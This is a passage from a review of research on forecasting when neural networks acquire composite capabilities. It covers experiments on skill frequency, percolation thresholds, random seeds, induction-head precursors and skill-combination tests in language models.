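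Five experiments of this kind are relevant to forecasting. In some, the researchers explained a jump only after seeing it, while in others they calculated when skills would appear without using the results they were predicting.

### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

The hypothesis of multiplicative emergence comes from an experiment with eight kinds of picture, each showing one circle or triangle that is red or blue and large or small. Okawa and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 such pictures. A diffusion model is a network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. They described each picture with three binary labels instead of words, so that poor language processing could not cause a failure.

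The training set covered only four of the eight kinds of picture: large red circles and the three kinds that differ from them in one attribute. Okawa and colleagues then asked the model for the other four. Three of these differ from the nearest training picture in one attribute, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, differs in two.

The model learned the new combinations in order of this distance. By the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. Until about the tenth, it drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour in training. Around the twentieth, it could draw the blue combinations that were one attribute away, and around the fortieth, it suddenly began to produce small blue triangles. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth attribute, the model again learned combinations in order of distance.

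The scoring affects how sudden the improvement looks. Okawa and colleagues trained three simple classifiers to recognise shape, colour and size, and defined accuracy as the product of the three scores. The product rule was therefore part of the measurement, not a finding. When they added the scores instead, progress looked smooth. If shape and size are always right and colour improves from 10% to 90%, the product rises from 0.10 to 0.90, but the average of the three rises only from 0.70 to 0.97. In the experiment, most of the jump in the product came from colour, which stayed poor until the last stage of training.

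Nobody predicted that the jump would come at the fortieth epoch. The coin-flip model came afterwards, and Okawa and colleagues support it by noting how closely its curves resemble the ones they had already found. Counting the attributes that differ gives the order in which capabilities appear, but not when.

They then repeated the experiment with 15,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. The order held only in part. One unseen combination appeared before the model had learned the training combinations, which they attribute to the larger number of women in the data. Training also ended before the model got every combination right. The measurements were rougher too, because the three classifiers were correct 96%, 86% and 95% of the time. If their errors were independent, even perfect pictures would have scored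 only about 78%.

The most useful finding of Okawa and colleagues for a forecaster may be how the number of training examples affects which skills a model learns. They varied the number of training pictures of one kind from 0 to 300. About 10 large blue circles were enough for the model to begin changing colours, but it learned to change shapes only after the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. They suggest that a developer who wants to keep a harmful ability out of a model might not need to remove every example from the training data, as long as the number left is below the threshold. But the developer would have to know the threshold for that skill, and in this experiment the thresholds differed even between two skills that seemed similarly difficult.

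### Predicting when single skills arrive

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) used the frequency of each skill to predict when a network would learn it. The network had to learn five *sparse parity* tasks. In each task, it receives 32 bits and must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The three bits differ from task to task, and the network isn't told which they are. A separate set of bits indicates which task to do. Knowing only two of the three relevant bits doesn't help, because the third can always flip the answer.

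In the main experiment, the $k$th task appears $k^{-1.6}$ times as often as the first, so the five tasks make up about 59%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 5% of the training examples.

To predict the learning curves, Nam and colleagues replaced the network with a much simpler model that can already compute all five parities and only has to learn how much weight to give each. The weight of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, one for each layer of the network. Each number grows at a rate that depends on the size of the other. Both start small, so at first almost nothing happens. Then each speeds up the other, and the skill arrives quickly. If $R_k$ is the strength of skill $k$ and $S$ its full strength, then after training time $T$

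$$\frac{R_k}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta f_k B^2 S T}},$$

where $R_k(0)$ is the strength at the start, $\eta$ the learning rate and $f_k$ the share of training examples that use the skill. The constant $B$ slows the simple model down to allow for the time a real network spends discovering which bits matter.

This curve is S-shaped and steep. A skill that starts at a thousandth of its full strength goes from 10% to 90% of full strength while training time nearly doubles. In the coin-flip model, training time must increase 22-fold for a single skill to make the same rise. Under this account, a capability can appear abruptly because the layers of a network reinforce each other, even if it doesn't combine separately learned skills.

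Nam and colleagues measured $B$ on a network that learned a single parity task, and found $B^2 = 1/22$. They then predicted all five curves of the five-task network without further adjustment. Since $f_k$ multiplies $T$ in the formula, a skill that is three times rarer takes three times as long to learn. The second skill should take 3.0 times as long to learn as the first, and the others 5.8, 9.2 and 13.1 times as long.

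They made similar predictions for data and for network size, again using one constant for each from the single-task case. The network needs about 800 examples of a skill to learn it, so learning the rarest of the five should require a training set of nearly 18,000 examples. It also needs about four neurons per skill, or 20 for all five.

The predictions were accurate about when each skill began to appear, but less accurate about what followed. In real networks, skills took longer than predicted to reach full strength, because several neurons share a skill and learn at different speeds. When the researchers varied the amount of data, skills rose more abruptly than predicted, perhaps because the network treats a handful of rare examples as noise. When they varied the number of neurons, the results differed a lot between runs, and a network sometimes learned a rare skill instead of a common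 one. They also trained a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, on skills with more unequal frequencies. The skills again appeared at times inversely proportional to their frequencies, which implies that the fifth took about 21 times as long to appear as the first.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why such a crude model works. When skills differ enough in frequency, the network has largely finished learning one before it makes much progress on the next, so the skills hardly interfere. The argument is weaker for skills that are about equally common.

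This is a real prediction, because the five-task runs played no part in setting the constants. But no input in the experiment requires two of the five skills, so it doesn't test whether a network can combine them. It does provide a way to predict when each skill will be learned, which the product rule lacks. A forecaster could use both to predict that a composite task becomes possible once its rarest skill is learned, but would have to assume that combining the skills requires no further learning.

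### The percolation threshold

Lubana and colleagues studied an artificial language that requires a network to combine words in ways it hasn't seen. The language has 900 entities, which are the things a sentence can be about, and 18,000 properties, both divided equally among ten classes such as people and devices. A property suits every entity in its class and no others, so a lawyer can be stoic but a telephone can't. In training, each entity appears with only a random 15% of the properties that suit it, and the network has to infer the rest.

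The researchers trained a small transformer with two layers on a constant supply of new sentences. Most of the training consisted of writing valid sentences, with smaller shares for putting scrambled sentences back in order and for building a sentence around given words. Learning went through three phases:

- After about 100 training steps, the network wrote grammatical sentences.
- At around 1,000 steps, just as its grammar reached its best level, it went from almost never to almost always matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects. Scores on unscrambling rose soon afterwards.
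- At around 10,000 steps, it began to improve at matching entities with descriptive properties. Until then it had scored little more than the 10% that comes from guessing among ten classes. It eventually reached 30–35%, although memorised pairs alone could have given it 20% at most.

Only the last of these improvements requires the network to handle combinations that are absent from its training text. Suppose the text mentions a tall man, a tall lawyer and a stoic man, but never a stoic lawyer. These pairs link lawyer to tall, tall to man, and man to stoic, so a network that can follow such chains could conclude that lawyers can be stoic. This only works if a chain exists, and Lubana and colleagues propose that the network starts to generalise when most entities and properties become connected.

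This is the percolation threshold again, now for a network that links entities to properties. If $|E|$ is the number of entities and $|K|$ the number of properties, and each possible pair appears in the training data with probability $p$, the threshold is

$$p_c \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{|E|\,|K|}}.$$

In one class, there are $90 \times 1{,}800 = 162{,}000$ possible pairs. The threshold is a fraction $1/\sqrt{162{,}000}$ of these, or about 0.0025, which is about 400 pairs. At the threshold, an entity has 4.5 observed properties on average, and each property leads to another 0.22 entities, so each entity reached leads to about one new entity ($4.5 \times 0.22 \approx 1$). With more observed pairs, a chain of linked entities keeps growing through the class instead of soon ending.

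Just above the threshold, the share of the class in the large cluster grows in proportion to the distance past it, so a plot would show a kink rather than a vertical step. The experiment fits this, since the score on descriptive properties began to climb at a fairly definite point and then rose steadily with the logarithm of training time.

Because the network is trained on more pairs over time, the theory implies that the kink should occur at a time proportional to $\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}$. Lubana and colleagues tested this by varying the number of properties, $|K|$, from 14,800 to 38,800. They estimated the exponent $a$ for which the transition time grows as $|K|^a$, which should be 0.5 if percolation explains the transition. They also expected that adding descriptive properties would not delay the learning of grammar and verbs, which don't depend on them.

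| Ability | Entities in the language | Observed exponent | Delay from 14,800 to 38,800 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and suitable verbs | 900 | 0 | none |
| Choosing suitable descriptive properties | 900 or 1,800 | about 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences | 900 | about 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences | 1,800 | about 2.0 | 6.9 times |

The theory therefore predicted the right shift for the underlying knowledge but far too small a shift for a task that uses it. Lubana and colleagues cannot explain the exponents of the unscrambling task, and suspect that some other mechanism also has to develop. Forecasters usually care about tasks people want done, and percolation theory's prediction failed for the task in this experiment.

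The successful match also has some weaknesses. The researchers estimated most of the exponents by eye, dividing the training time by different powers of $|K|$ and looking for the power at which the curves lined up. For one measure of descriptive knowledge, any exponent between 0.5 and 1.0 looked plausible until they changed how they scaled the vertical axis. For unscrambling with 900 entities, they also located the transitions by fitting lines, which gave an exponent of 1.4, close to the 1.5 they had found by eye.

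The researchers proposed the percolation model to explain the transition after they had already seen that more properties delayed it. The value of 0.5 comes from existing mathematics, not from a fit, which makes the agreement more convincing, but they checked it against the same curves.

The threshold also doesn't predict when the transition will happen during training. About a quarter of the sentences describe an entity, and the network sees 128 sentences per step, so after about 130 steps it should have seen the roughly 4,000 pairs that the ten classes need. The transition came thousands of steps later. A network presumably has to see a pair several times to learn it, and then learn to follow chains. A forecaster would need to observe at least one transition before using the theory to estimate how far the transition would shift in a different language.

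### Unlocked by a single fact

Percolation requires hundreds of links, but sometimes one is enough. Suppose someone has complete street maps of two towns, drawn to the same scale and with north at the top, but doesn't know where the towns are relative to each other. They can't give the direction from a church in one town to a school in the other. Once they learn that a certain shop in one town is ten kilometres east of a certain bridge in the other, they can work out every such direction.

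*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) created a situation of this kind for small networks. Each network represents entities as positions in a 16-dimensional space and relations as displacements that are the same from any starting point, like "one street north". The networks first learned two grids of entities that shared these relations, with no fact connecting the grids. Rydel then added a single linking fact to the training data of some networks and continued training identical copies without it.

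Before training on the fact that linked the two grids, the networks correctly answered at most about one of 80 questions comparing entities across them. After 30,000 more epochs, networks trained with the link averaged 78 to 80 correct answers, while those trained without it still got at most one. The gain was sudden in terms of data, because it required only one added fact, but not in training time. Networks with one layer took a median of 24,000 epochs to reach 72 correct answers, and those with three layers took about 2,250. Most of the linked networks also forgot at least one of the original facts. Of 468 networks that did so, 467 recovered.

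Networks that were about to succeed and networks that never would had both learned the two grids perfectly but could barely relate them, so testing the component skills would not have distinguished them. Rydel gives a criterion that does. If every arrangement of positions that fits the training facts gives the same answer to a question, the network can learn that answer with more training. If some arrangements fit all the facts but give different answers, more training on those facts can't determine which answer is right.

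In a related test, the networks had to learn that following one relation and then another is equivalent to following a third. The initial facts did not determine this rule. With one linking fact added, the networks correctly answered 77% to 100% of the held-out questions, depending on the number of layers, compared with 3% to 11% without it.

Rydel's theory also predicts when a network will learn a rule. In another experiment, each network learned 16 rules of this kind, which differed in how many facts supported them and how often those facts appeared. Rydel calculated when each rule would start giving correct answers on unseen cases, using only the training facts and the network's starting weights. Across 200 artificial worlds, the median error was zero epochs, and at least 98.8% of the predictions were within 25 epochs of the true time. These errors are small compared with the time the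 rules took to learn, which in one-layer networks had medians between 4,000 and 21,000 epochs.

This is the most accurate prediction in these experiments. A formula gives it for one-layer networks, but for two or three layers Rydel starts from the network's own initial weights and follows the equations of learning step by step, which is much like training a slightly idealised copy. The networks are also linear, so they lack the nonlinear operations that give ordinary networks most of their power, and every relation in their data is a simple displacement. Rydel notes that the experiments do not show whether the theory extends beyond this setting.

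A gap in the training data can also cause an ordinary nonlinear network to generalise incorrectly. Okawa and colleagues trained a second image model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. This set includes every shape, colour and size, but all the small objects are triangles. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. The training images are consistent with the size label meaning either "small" or "small and triangular", and the model incorrectly learned the second meaning. The model made no errors in a mirrored version of the design, so this kind of gap doesn't always cause a failure.

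Adding the missing examples did not help much here. Okawa and colleagues tried *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning on large blue triangles did not fix the error, and fine-tuning on small circles, the pictures the model had got wrong, overwrote what it had learned before. When someone fine-tunes a weaker model to predict what a stronger one will do, a poor result may therefore mean that the ability is far off, or only that the weaker model picked up a habit that a little extra training can't undo.

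### Smooth odds and sudden outcomes

In the predictions so far, the data and the size of the network determine a skill's arrival. Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, networks that differed only in their seed split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums well and one that mostly failed.

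As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. But the share of networks with more than 20% accuracy rose steadily, and so did the average accuracy of those networks.

Developers of large models usually train only one model of each size, so an ability can seem to appear suddenly even if the chance of acquiring it rises smoothly with size. Suppose that five sizes of model have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of acquiring an ability, and that many developers each train one model per size. About 57% of them will see a clean jump, where every model fails up to some size and every larger one succeeds. The jump can fall between any two neighbouring sizes, so its location will vary between developers. Another 41% will see a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. No developer can tell from its own results that the odds rose evenly.

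Averages over many runs can also mislead. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that within some size ranges, average accuracy fell as networks grew. It fell only because fewer networks succeeded, while the average among successful networks kept rising.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the network's largest loss on any single token, which varies continuously, so strict marking alone does not explain the split. For the two clusters they found on MMLU, a statistical test on the loss rejected the hypothesis of a single group ($p < 0.001$).

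The only true threshold was at three layers, where successful runs appeared abruptly. Single-layer networks never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, although they were perfect at the lengths they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues take three layers as the minimum capacity for the task, which is well below the size at which most networks succeed. A developer who trains one model just above the minimum will probably see it fail and may conclude that the ability is a long way off, when another seed would have produced it.

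In the MMLU experiment, larger models and models trained on a larger share of exam questions were more likely to score around chance or better. When exam questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. Above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. A model with three times as many parameters reached that level consistently at 10%, where copies of the smaller model had split into two groups.

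The copies were not independent models, because only their last attention layer and output layer started out different. They also got little extra training. A frontier model gets far more training on most skills, which may make its chance of learning them so close to certain that the random seed hardly matters. For a skill that is rare in the training data, the chance could still be intermediate.

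*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* adds a possible source of the randomness. Zhao and colleagues first released the paper in 2025 and presented a revised version at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. To use its context, a transformer has to learn which earlier tokens to look at, using components called attention heads. In artificial tasks, the difficulty of learning such a pattern depended on context length and on how few tokens mattered, and networks with more heads learned more efficiently. Larger models also acquired abilities earlier on average. A possible explanation is that each extra head gives the network another chance to find the right pattern.

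Narrowing the range of dates for a particular network therefore takes a signal from inside its own training run, such as Howe's precursor.

### Knowing the skills in advance

In all five experiments, the researchers knew which skills or facts the task required and how often each appeared in training, because they had chosen both themselves. The predictions depend on this information to different degrees. In the parity problem, the arrival time of a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so a forecaster who thinks a skill is twice as common as it is will expect it in half the time. In the percolation experiment, getting the number of properties wrong by a factor of two shifts the predicted transition by only about 40%. In Rydel's two grids, a forecaster who overlooks a single fact will predict that the network will never produce 80 answers that it is already learning to produce.

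Nobody has a list of the skills that make up a capability like finding flaws in software. Text doesn't come with labels for the skills it exercises, so nobody can simply count them either. A forecaster could guess at a list, but even a reasonable guess can fail. In the image experiment, the model couldn't draw a small circle, even though "small" and "circle" both looked like skills it had practised.

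Nam and colleagues hope to extend their model to language by treating a complex skill as a sum of simpler, independent ones, an assumption that differs from the product rule. Lubana and colleagues instead suggest identifying a structure that many tasks rely on, as unscrambling relied on grammar, and writing a test for it. Researchers could then use the test to tell when a new model is about to improve at all of those tasks during training. They propose starting with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints, copies of each model saved at many points during training.

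## Observing language models during training

Besides Pythia, several other families of language models have public checkpoints. Researchers can use these to test whether models trained on ordinary text learn component skills before composite ones, and early enough for the component skills to serve as a warning. These tests are much less controlled than artificial experiments, because nobody chose how often each skill appears in the training text and most models have only one training run.

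### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, forming a plural or translating a word from French. Another 38 tasks were composite, mostly chains of simple ones. For example, a model given "run" has to answer "RUNNING", which requires both the -ing form and capitals. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training. They defined emergence as the first checkpoint where accuracy on a task passed 80%.

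The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size, although Crystal's training data contained much more code.

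Part of this agreement comes from how Liu and colleagues measured it. Tasks that a model never learned are tied for last place, so failing at the same hard tasks also raises the agreement between two models. The agreement depends more on the definition of emergence. If a task instead counts as learned once a model reaches a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation drops to about 0.5, and for one pair of models it is below 0.1. Liu and colleagues reply that a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. That is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold, but the shared order may then largely reflect how difficult the tasks are, since any model will pass 80% early on an easy task.

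Other work also finds regularities. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. As training went on, all the models' predictions came to reflect the statistics of longer and longer sequences of words. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) tested the largest Pythia model on school mathematics. After 28,000 training steps, it was best at a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, it did equally well on first-grade word problems, and about halfway through training it began to handle sixth-grade exponents.

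A stable order doesn't show when each skill will appear, however, and developers can change the timing by changing the training data. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained four copies of a 254-million-parameter network on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Three of them first received about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data. The copy that started on proofs in formal logic reached an average of 80% on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks 36 billion tokens sooner than the copy trained only on web text.

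The loss barely reflected such differences. The copy trained first on logic and another trained first on strings of nested brackets both ended with a loss of about 2.40, but they scored 87% and 80% on the tasks, respectively. Cheng and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of that gap may be due to chance. Still, a forecaster who used pretraining loss to predict when these skills would appear would have expected the same scores from both.

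### Composite tasks and their components

The order is useful to a forecaster only if the appearance of the components provides information about the composite task. Liu and colleagues found that the composite task appeared no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases. The expected order failed in the other 22 cases (29%). The composite task appeared before one of its two components in 19 of these and before both in 3.

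"No earlier" includes ties. Neighbouring checkpoints were often tens of billions of tokens apart, so a composite task could easily pass 80% at the same checkpoint as its last component. A tie fits the hypothesis but gives no warning. Liu and colleagues don't count ties separately, so it's unclear how many of the 54 successes would have given a forecaster any warning.

The reversed cases suggest problems with the component tests. If a task requires a skill, a model that lacks the skill can't do the task. So when a model passes the composite task but fails a component test, either the test measured something else or the model solved the task another way. All three cases in which the composite came before both components involved picking out the first letter. The study's example of the simple version is finding the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions give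 the model a single word, which may be easier. Qu's models, which used an operation correctly inside longer problems but failed at it in isolation, would have misled a forecaster in the same way.

A model can also have the component skills but lack the composite ability. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about people, such as their birth dates and closest friends. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly. By the product rule, they should have been right about 94% of the time when asked when someone's closest friend was born, but they failed at such questions.

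After training on text that combined facts about some people, the models could answer new kinds of combined question about those people, but never about people who appeared only in single facts. This limit applies when the models answer without writing intermediate steps. A model that first writes down the friend's name only has to answer two single-fact questions. So whether good component scores are a false alarm may depend on whether the model can write out intermediate steps.

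### Predicting a learning curve

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task changes throughout training, using *function vectors*, which summarise how a model represents a task internally.

At every layer, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. Suppose a prompt gives the examples "run, running" and "eat, eating", and then the word "walk". At the last token, just before the model answers, these numbers have to reflect both the word and the task. Averaging them over many prompts with different words cancels out most of what is particular to each word, so the average, called the function vector, mainly represents the task of forming the -ing word. For one model, Liu and colleagues averaged only the output of the attention heads that had the most effect on the answers. For the other models, they averaged all the numbers at one layer.

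To predict the curve for a composite task, they set its scores aside and compared its function vector with those of the other tasks. The predicted accuracy at training step $t$ is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{a}(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t),$$

where $a_j(t)$ is the model's accuracy on task $j$ at that step. The weights $w_j$ depend on how similar the function vectors are, and they stay the same throughout training.

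Over 26 composite tasks, the average $R^2$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures whether they rise and fall together but not whether their values match. A prediction of exactly half the true accuracy at every step would get a perfect score. The mean absolute error, which does measure the gap between values, ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

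In a second version of the test, which is the most relevant to theories of skill composition, Liu and colleagues predicted the composite curves from simple tasks alone. Averaged over nine models, $R^2$ fell from 0.75 to 0.69, though it rose in two of them. The mean absolute error, however, grew from 0.105 to 0.240. Component skills thus predict the shape of the curve fairly well but not its level. With a typical error of 24 percentage points, a model predicted to reach 50% accuracy may actually score about 26% or 74%.

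Other composite tasks presumably supply the missing information because they share the difficulty of combining skills, which Liu and colleagues call a composition bottleneck. They don't compare composite scores with the product of the component scores, so their results don't show whether the product rule would have predicted the level better than a weighted sum.

Even with all the tasks included, this method can't warn of a jump in advance, because the formula uses accuracy on the other tasks at step $t$ to estimate accuracy on the composite task at the same step. It could still spare a developer some testing.

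The function vectors may also be unavailable when a forecaster needs them. Liu and colleagues averaged only over prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model must already succeed at the composite task at least some of the time. They used one vector per task and didn't state which checkpoint it came from. If it came from the final checkpoint, a developer could make the predictions only after training had ended. A forecaster might instead take the similarities between tasks from an older, finished model, since different models learn the tasks in a similar order, but the study did not test this.

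The test also left out tasks whose scores hardly changed during training. Most of these required the model to reverse a word, and accuracy stayed near zero. Including these tasks could have shown whether the method raises false alarms.

### Two attention heads

Researchers have identified the components of one composite ability inside the network and can measure them directly. This is the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Anna Kowalski" and later says "Anna", a model with this ability will predict "Kowalski", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

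A transformer does this with its attention heads. At each position, a head computes a *query*, which describes what to look for, and compares it with a *key* at every earlier position. It then copies information mainly from the positions whose keys match. Continuing a pattern takes two kinds of head, in different layers:

- A *previous-token head* looks one position back. At "Kowalski", it stores the information that the token before was "Anna".
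- An *induction head*, in a later layer, looks for a position where the stored token matches the current one. At the second "Anna", it finds "Kowalski" and raises the probability that this name comes next.

The induction head depends on information that the previous-token head has stored. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes a language model in which removing both previous-token heads reduced an induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a training experiment in which researchers built the previous-token step into the network's design. Single-layer networks then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper networks learned it sooner than usual.

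Induction heads form abruptly, and a developer can estimate when from the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $U$ is the number of training steps before the heads begin to form, $B$ the number of passages the model reads per step, and $C$ the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the number of passages reduces the steps by 23% but increases the amount of text required by 55%. For models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed amounts of text had a correlation of 0.986.

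Model size made no significant difference. One can therefore predict this jump before training starts, but it occurs during training rather than between one model size and the next. Induction heads did not form at all when Aoyama and colleagues used passages of 16 tokens or fewer, or text in which few word pairs were repeated.

Induction heads may be a stage on the way to something more complex. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with heads that carry function vectors in 12 language models. The models, especially the larger ones, relied mostly on the function-vector heads to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Many of the function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

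### A forecast for each training run

The formula predicts the same step for every network with the same settings, even though the random seed also affects the timing. Howe tried to predict this remaining variation from a precursor, the previous-token head. In the 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their seed, the ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In each network, it appeared 825 to 1,125 steps after the head's score passed 0.10.

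Someone who had seen these results could have predicted, before training a similar network, that its jump would come between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor gives less notice but narrows the range from 1,750 steps to 300. The rule based on training loss gave almost no warning, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. The first small improvements in copying did not help predict when the jump would come (rank correlation −0.03).

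Howe then finalized the rule, published it, and trained new networks to test it. The predicted interval contained the event in all 10 runs for wider networks that saw fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 runs for a different artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each had only three runs in which the ability could not form.

These successes depended on the new settings not changing the pace of learning much. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, the gap between precursor and ability became 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of passages per step had a similar effect. Across 80 runs, the ratio of the step at which the ability appeared to the step at which the alarm went off was more stable than the gap. This ratio was typically about 1.19.

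A rule based on this ratio, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36, was right in all five runs of a further blind test at a new learning rate. But the interval is much wider than before. After an alarm at step 5,000, it runs from step 5,550 to 6,800. Howe has no explanation for the ratio, so there is little reason to assume that it holds for other abilities.

The hardest test concerned false alarms. In the first artificial language, a previous-token head was useful only for continuing patterns, and networks that never saw such patterns did not form one. The ten false alarms in ten blocked runs came from a second language, in which the previous token also helps predict the next one directly, so networks formed the head even though they could not learn to copy.

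A stricter rule, which also required copying to have begun to improve, gave none. In the ten networks that acquired the ability, it perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Because the stricter rule requires an early sign of the composite ability, it does not forecast from the component alone.

Most component skills that concern a forecaster are like the previous-token head in the second language. Reading code, for example, has many uses besides finding security flaws. A model will probably learn to read code whether or not it later learns to find those flaws, so the first skill alone is weak evidence that the dangerous one will follow.

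### From two layers to frontier models

Howe also looked for the precursor in public checkpoints and found that it came before the ability in all three model families. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet continue repeated patterns. The model could do so at the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion tokens, so the head could have preceded the ability by anything up to 20 billion tokens. In Pythia, the ability appeared at the same checkpoint in all five versions tested, so there were no differences in timing to predict.

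Forecasting a frontier model's capabilities would be harder. Researchers already knew the precursor of induction heads, but most capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Developers also train a frontier model only once, so they don't have 30 identical runs to calibrate an interval. Howe considers it feasible to remove the relevant training data so that a run can't acquire a given capability at any scale, and recommends that developers build a library of such runs. They would still need to recalibrate if changes in the training recipe altered the pace of learning.

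Induction heads also form very early, after 64 million to 3 billion tokens according to Aoyama and colleagues. That is at most 0.3% of a trillion-token training run. An ability that appears late will have many more components, and those components will have had much more training time to acquire other uses.

Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually study a mechanism in the finished network, work out how to measure it, and then trace it back through saved checkpoints. Howe's blind tests are an exception, but they cover only one ability in small networks.

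### Searching for unknown precursors

With a general warning sign, researchers would not need to know the mechanism behind a capability jump. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) proposes a measure, RankMe, that estimates how many independent directions a network uses to represent a task's prompts. This number falls sharply early in training and then recovers. In small networks trained on eight artificial tasks, the fall always came before the network learned the harder tasks, such as multiplication.

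Billa found the same sequence in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a logical deduction test was still 0% at step 10,000, then rose to 24% by step 50,000 and 50% by step 143,000. RankMe reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the improvement. But RankMe fell similarly early on every other test, so the long lead may not be meaningful.

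The signal also appeared in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, whose accuracy on the deduction test peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. A forecaster who treated the signal as a warning of a capability jump would have been wrong about this smaller model. Billa acknowledges that RankMe doesn't predict which of several hard tasks a network will learn first.

Another approach is to look for component skills that nobody has thought to test. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for sudden improvements that may not show up in a smooth loss curve. Its method, POLCA, divides the change in each token's loss among the directions in which the network's parameters moved. It then groups tokens whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

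Researchers tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter network that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by digit position. It did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column, and carries made up at most about half of any group. With POLCA, carries made up 97% of one group. In a 40-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups for particular grammatical constructions, some of which improved suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

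POLCA works only after the fact, and it needs far more checkpoints than developers of large models usually keep. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues took measurements every 20 training steps, while the OLMo checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. A developer could apply the method to a small model and use the groups to list component skills to test in a larger one. So far, the groups correspond to skills such as carrying a digit or choosing a preposition, and someone would still have to work out which of these skills a capability like finding software flaws requires.

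## Measuring skill combination in finished models

Anyone who can query a finished model can check the product rule without knowing how the model was trained. A composite score below the product of the separate skill scores may reflect difficulty combining the skills or using them inside a longer task. A score above it may occur because mistakes in different skills fall on the same items, because the model corrects some of its mistakes, or because it takes a shortcut that avoids some of the skills.

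### Writing with several skills at once

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested Arora and Goyal's claim that larger models can combine more skills. They listed 101 skills of language and reasoning, such as using a metaphor, and 100 topics, such as sewing. For each test they drew one topic and $k$ skills at random, then asked a model to use all the skills in a text of at most $k-1$ sentences on that topic. Every skill had a Wikipedia entry or listing, so each had presumably appeared in the models' training data. The researchers needed more than seven minutes per question when they took the four-skill test themselves.

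GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. Each model had three tries at each of 100 combinations, and the best try counted. The published averages allow a rough check of the product rule.

| Skills requested | GPT-4: share of skills shown | GPT-4: product | GPT-4: all skills shown | GPT-3.5: share of skills shown | GPT-3.5: product | GPT-3.5: all skills shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 97% | 75% | 56% | 60% |
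| 3 | 88% | 68% | 70% | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 55% | 54% | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 38% | 51% | 3% | 16% |
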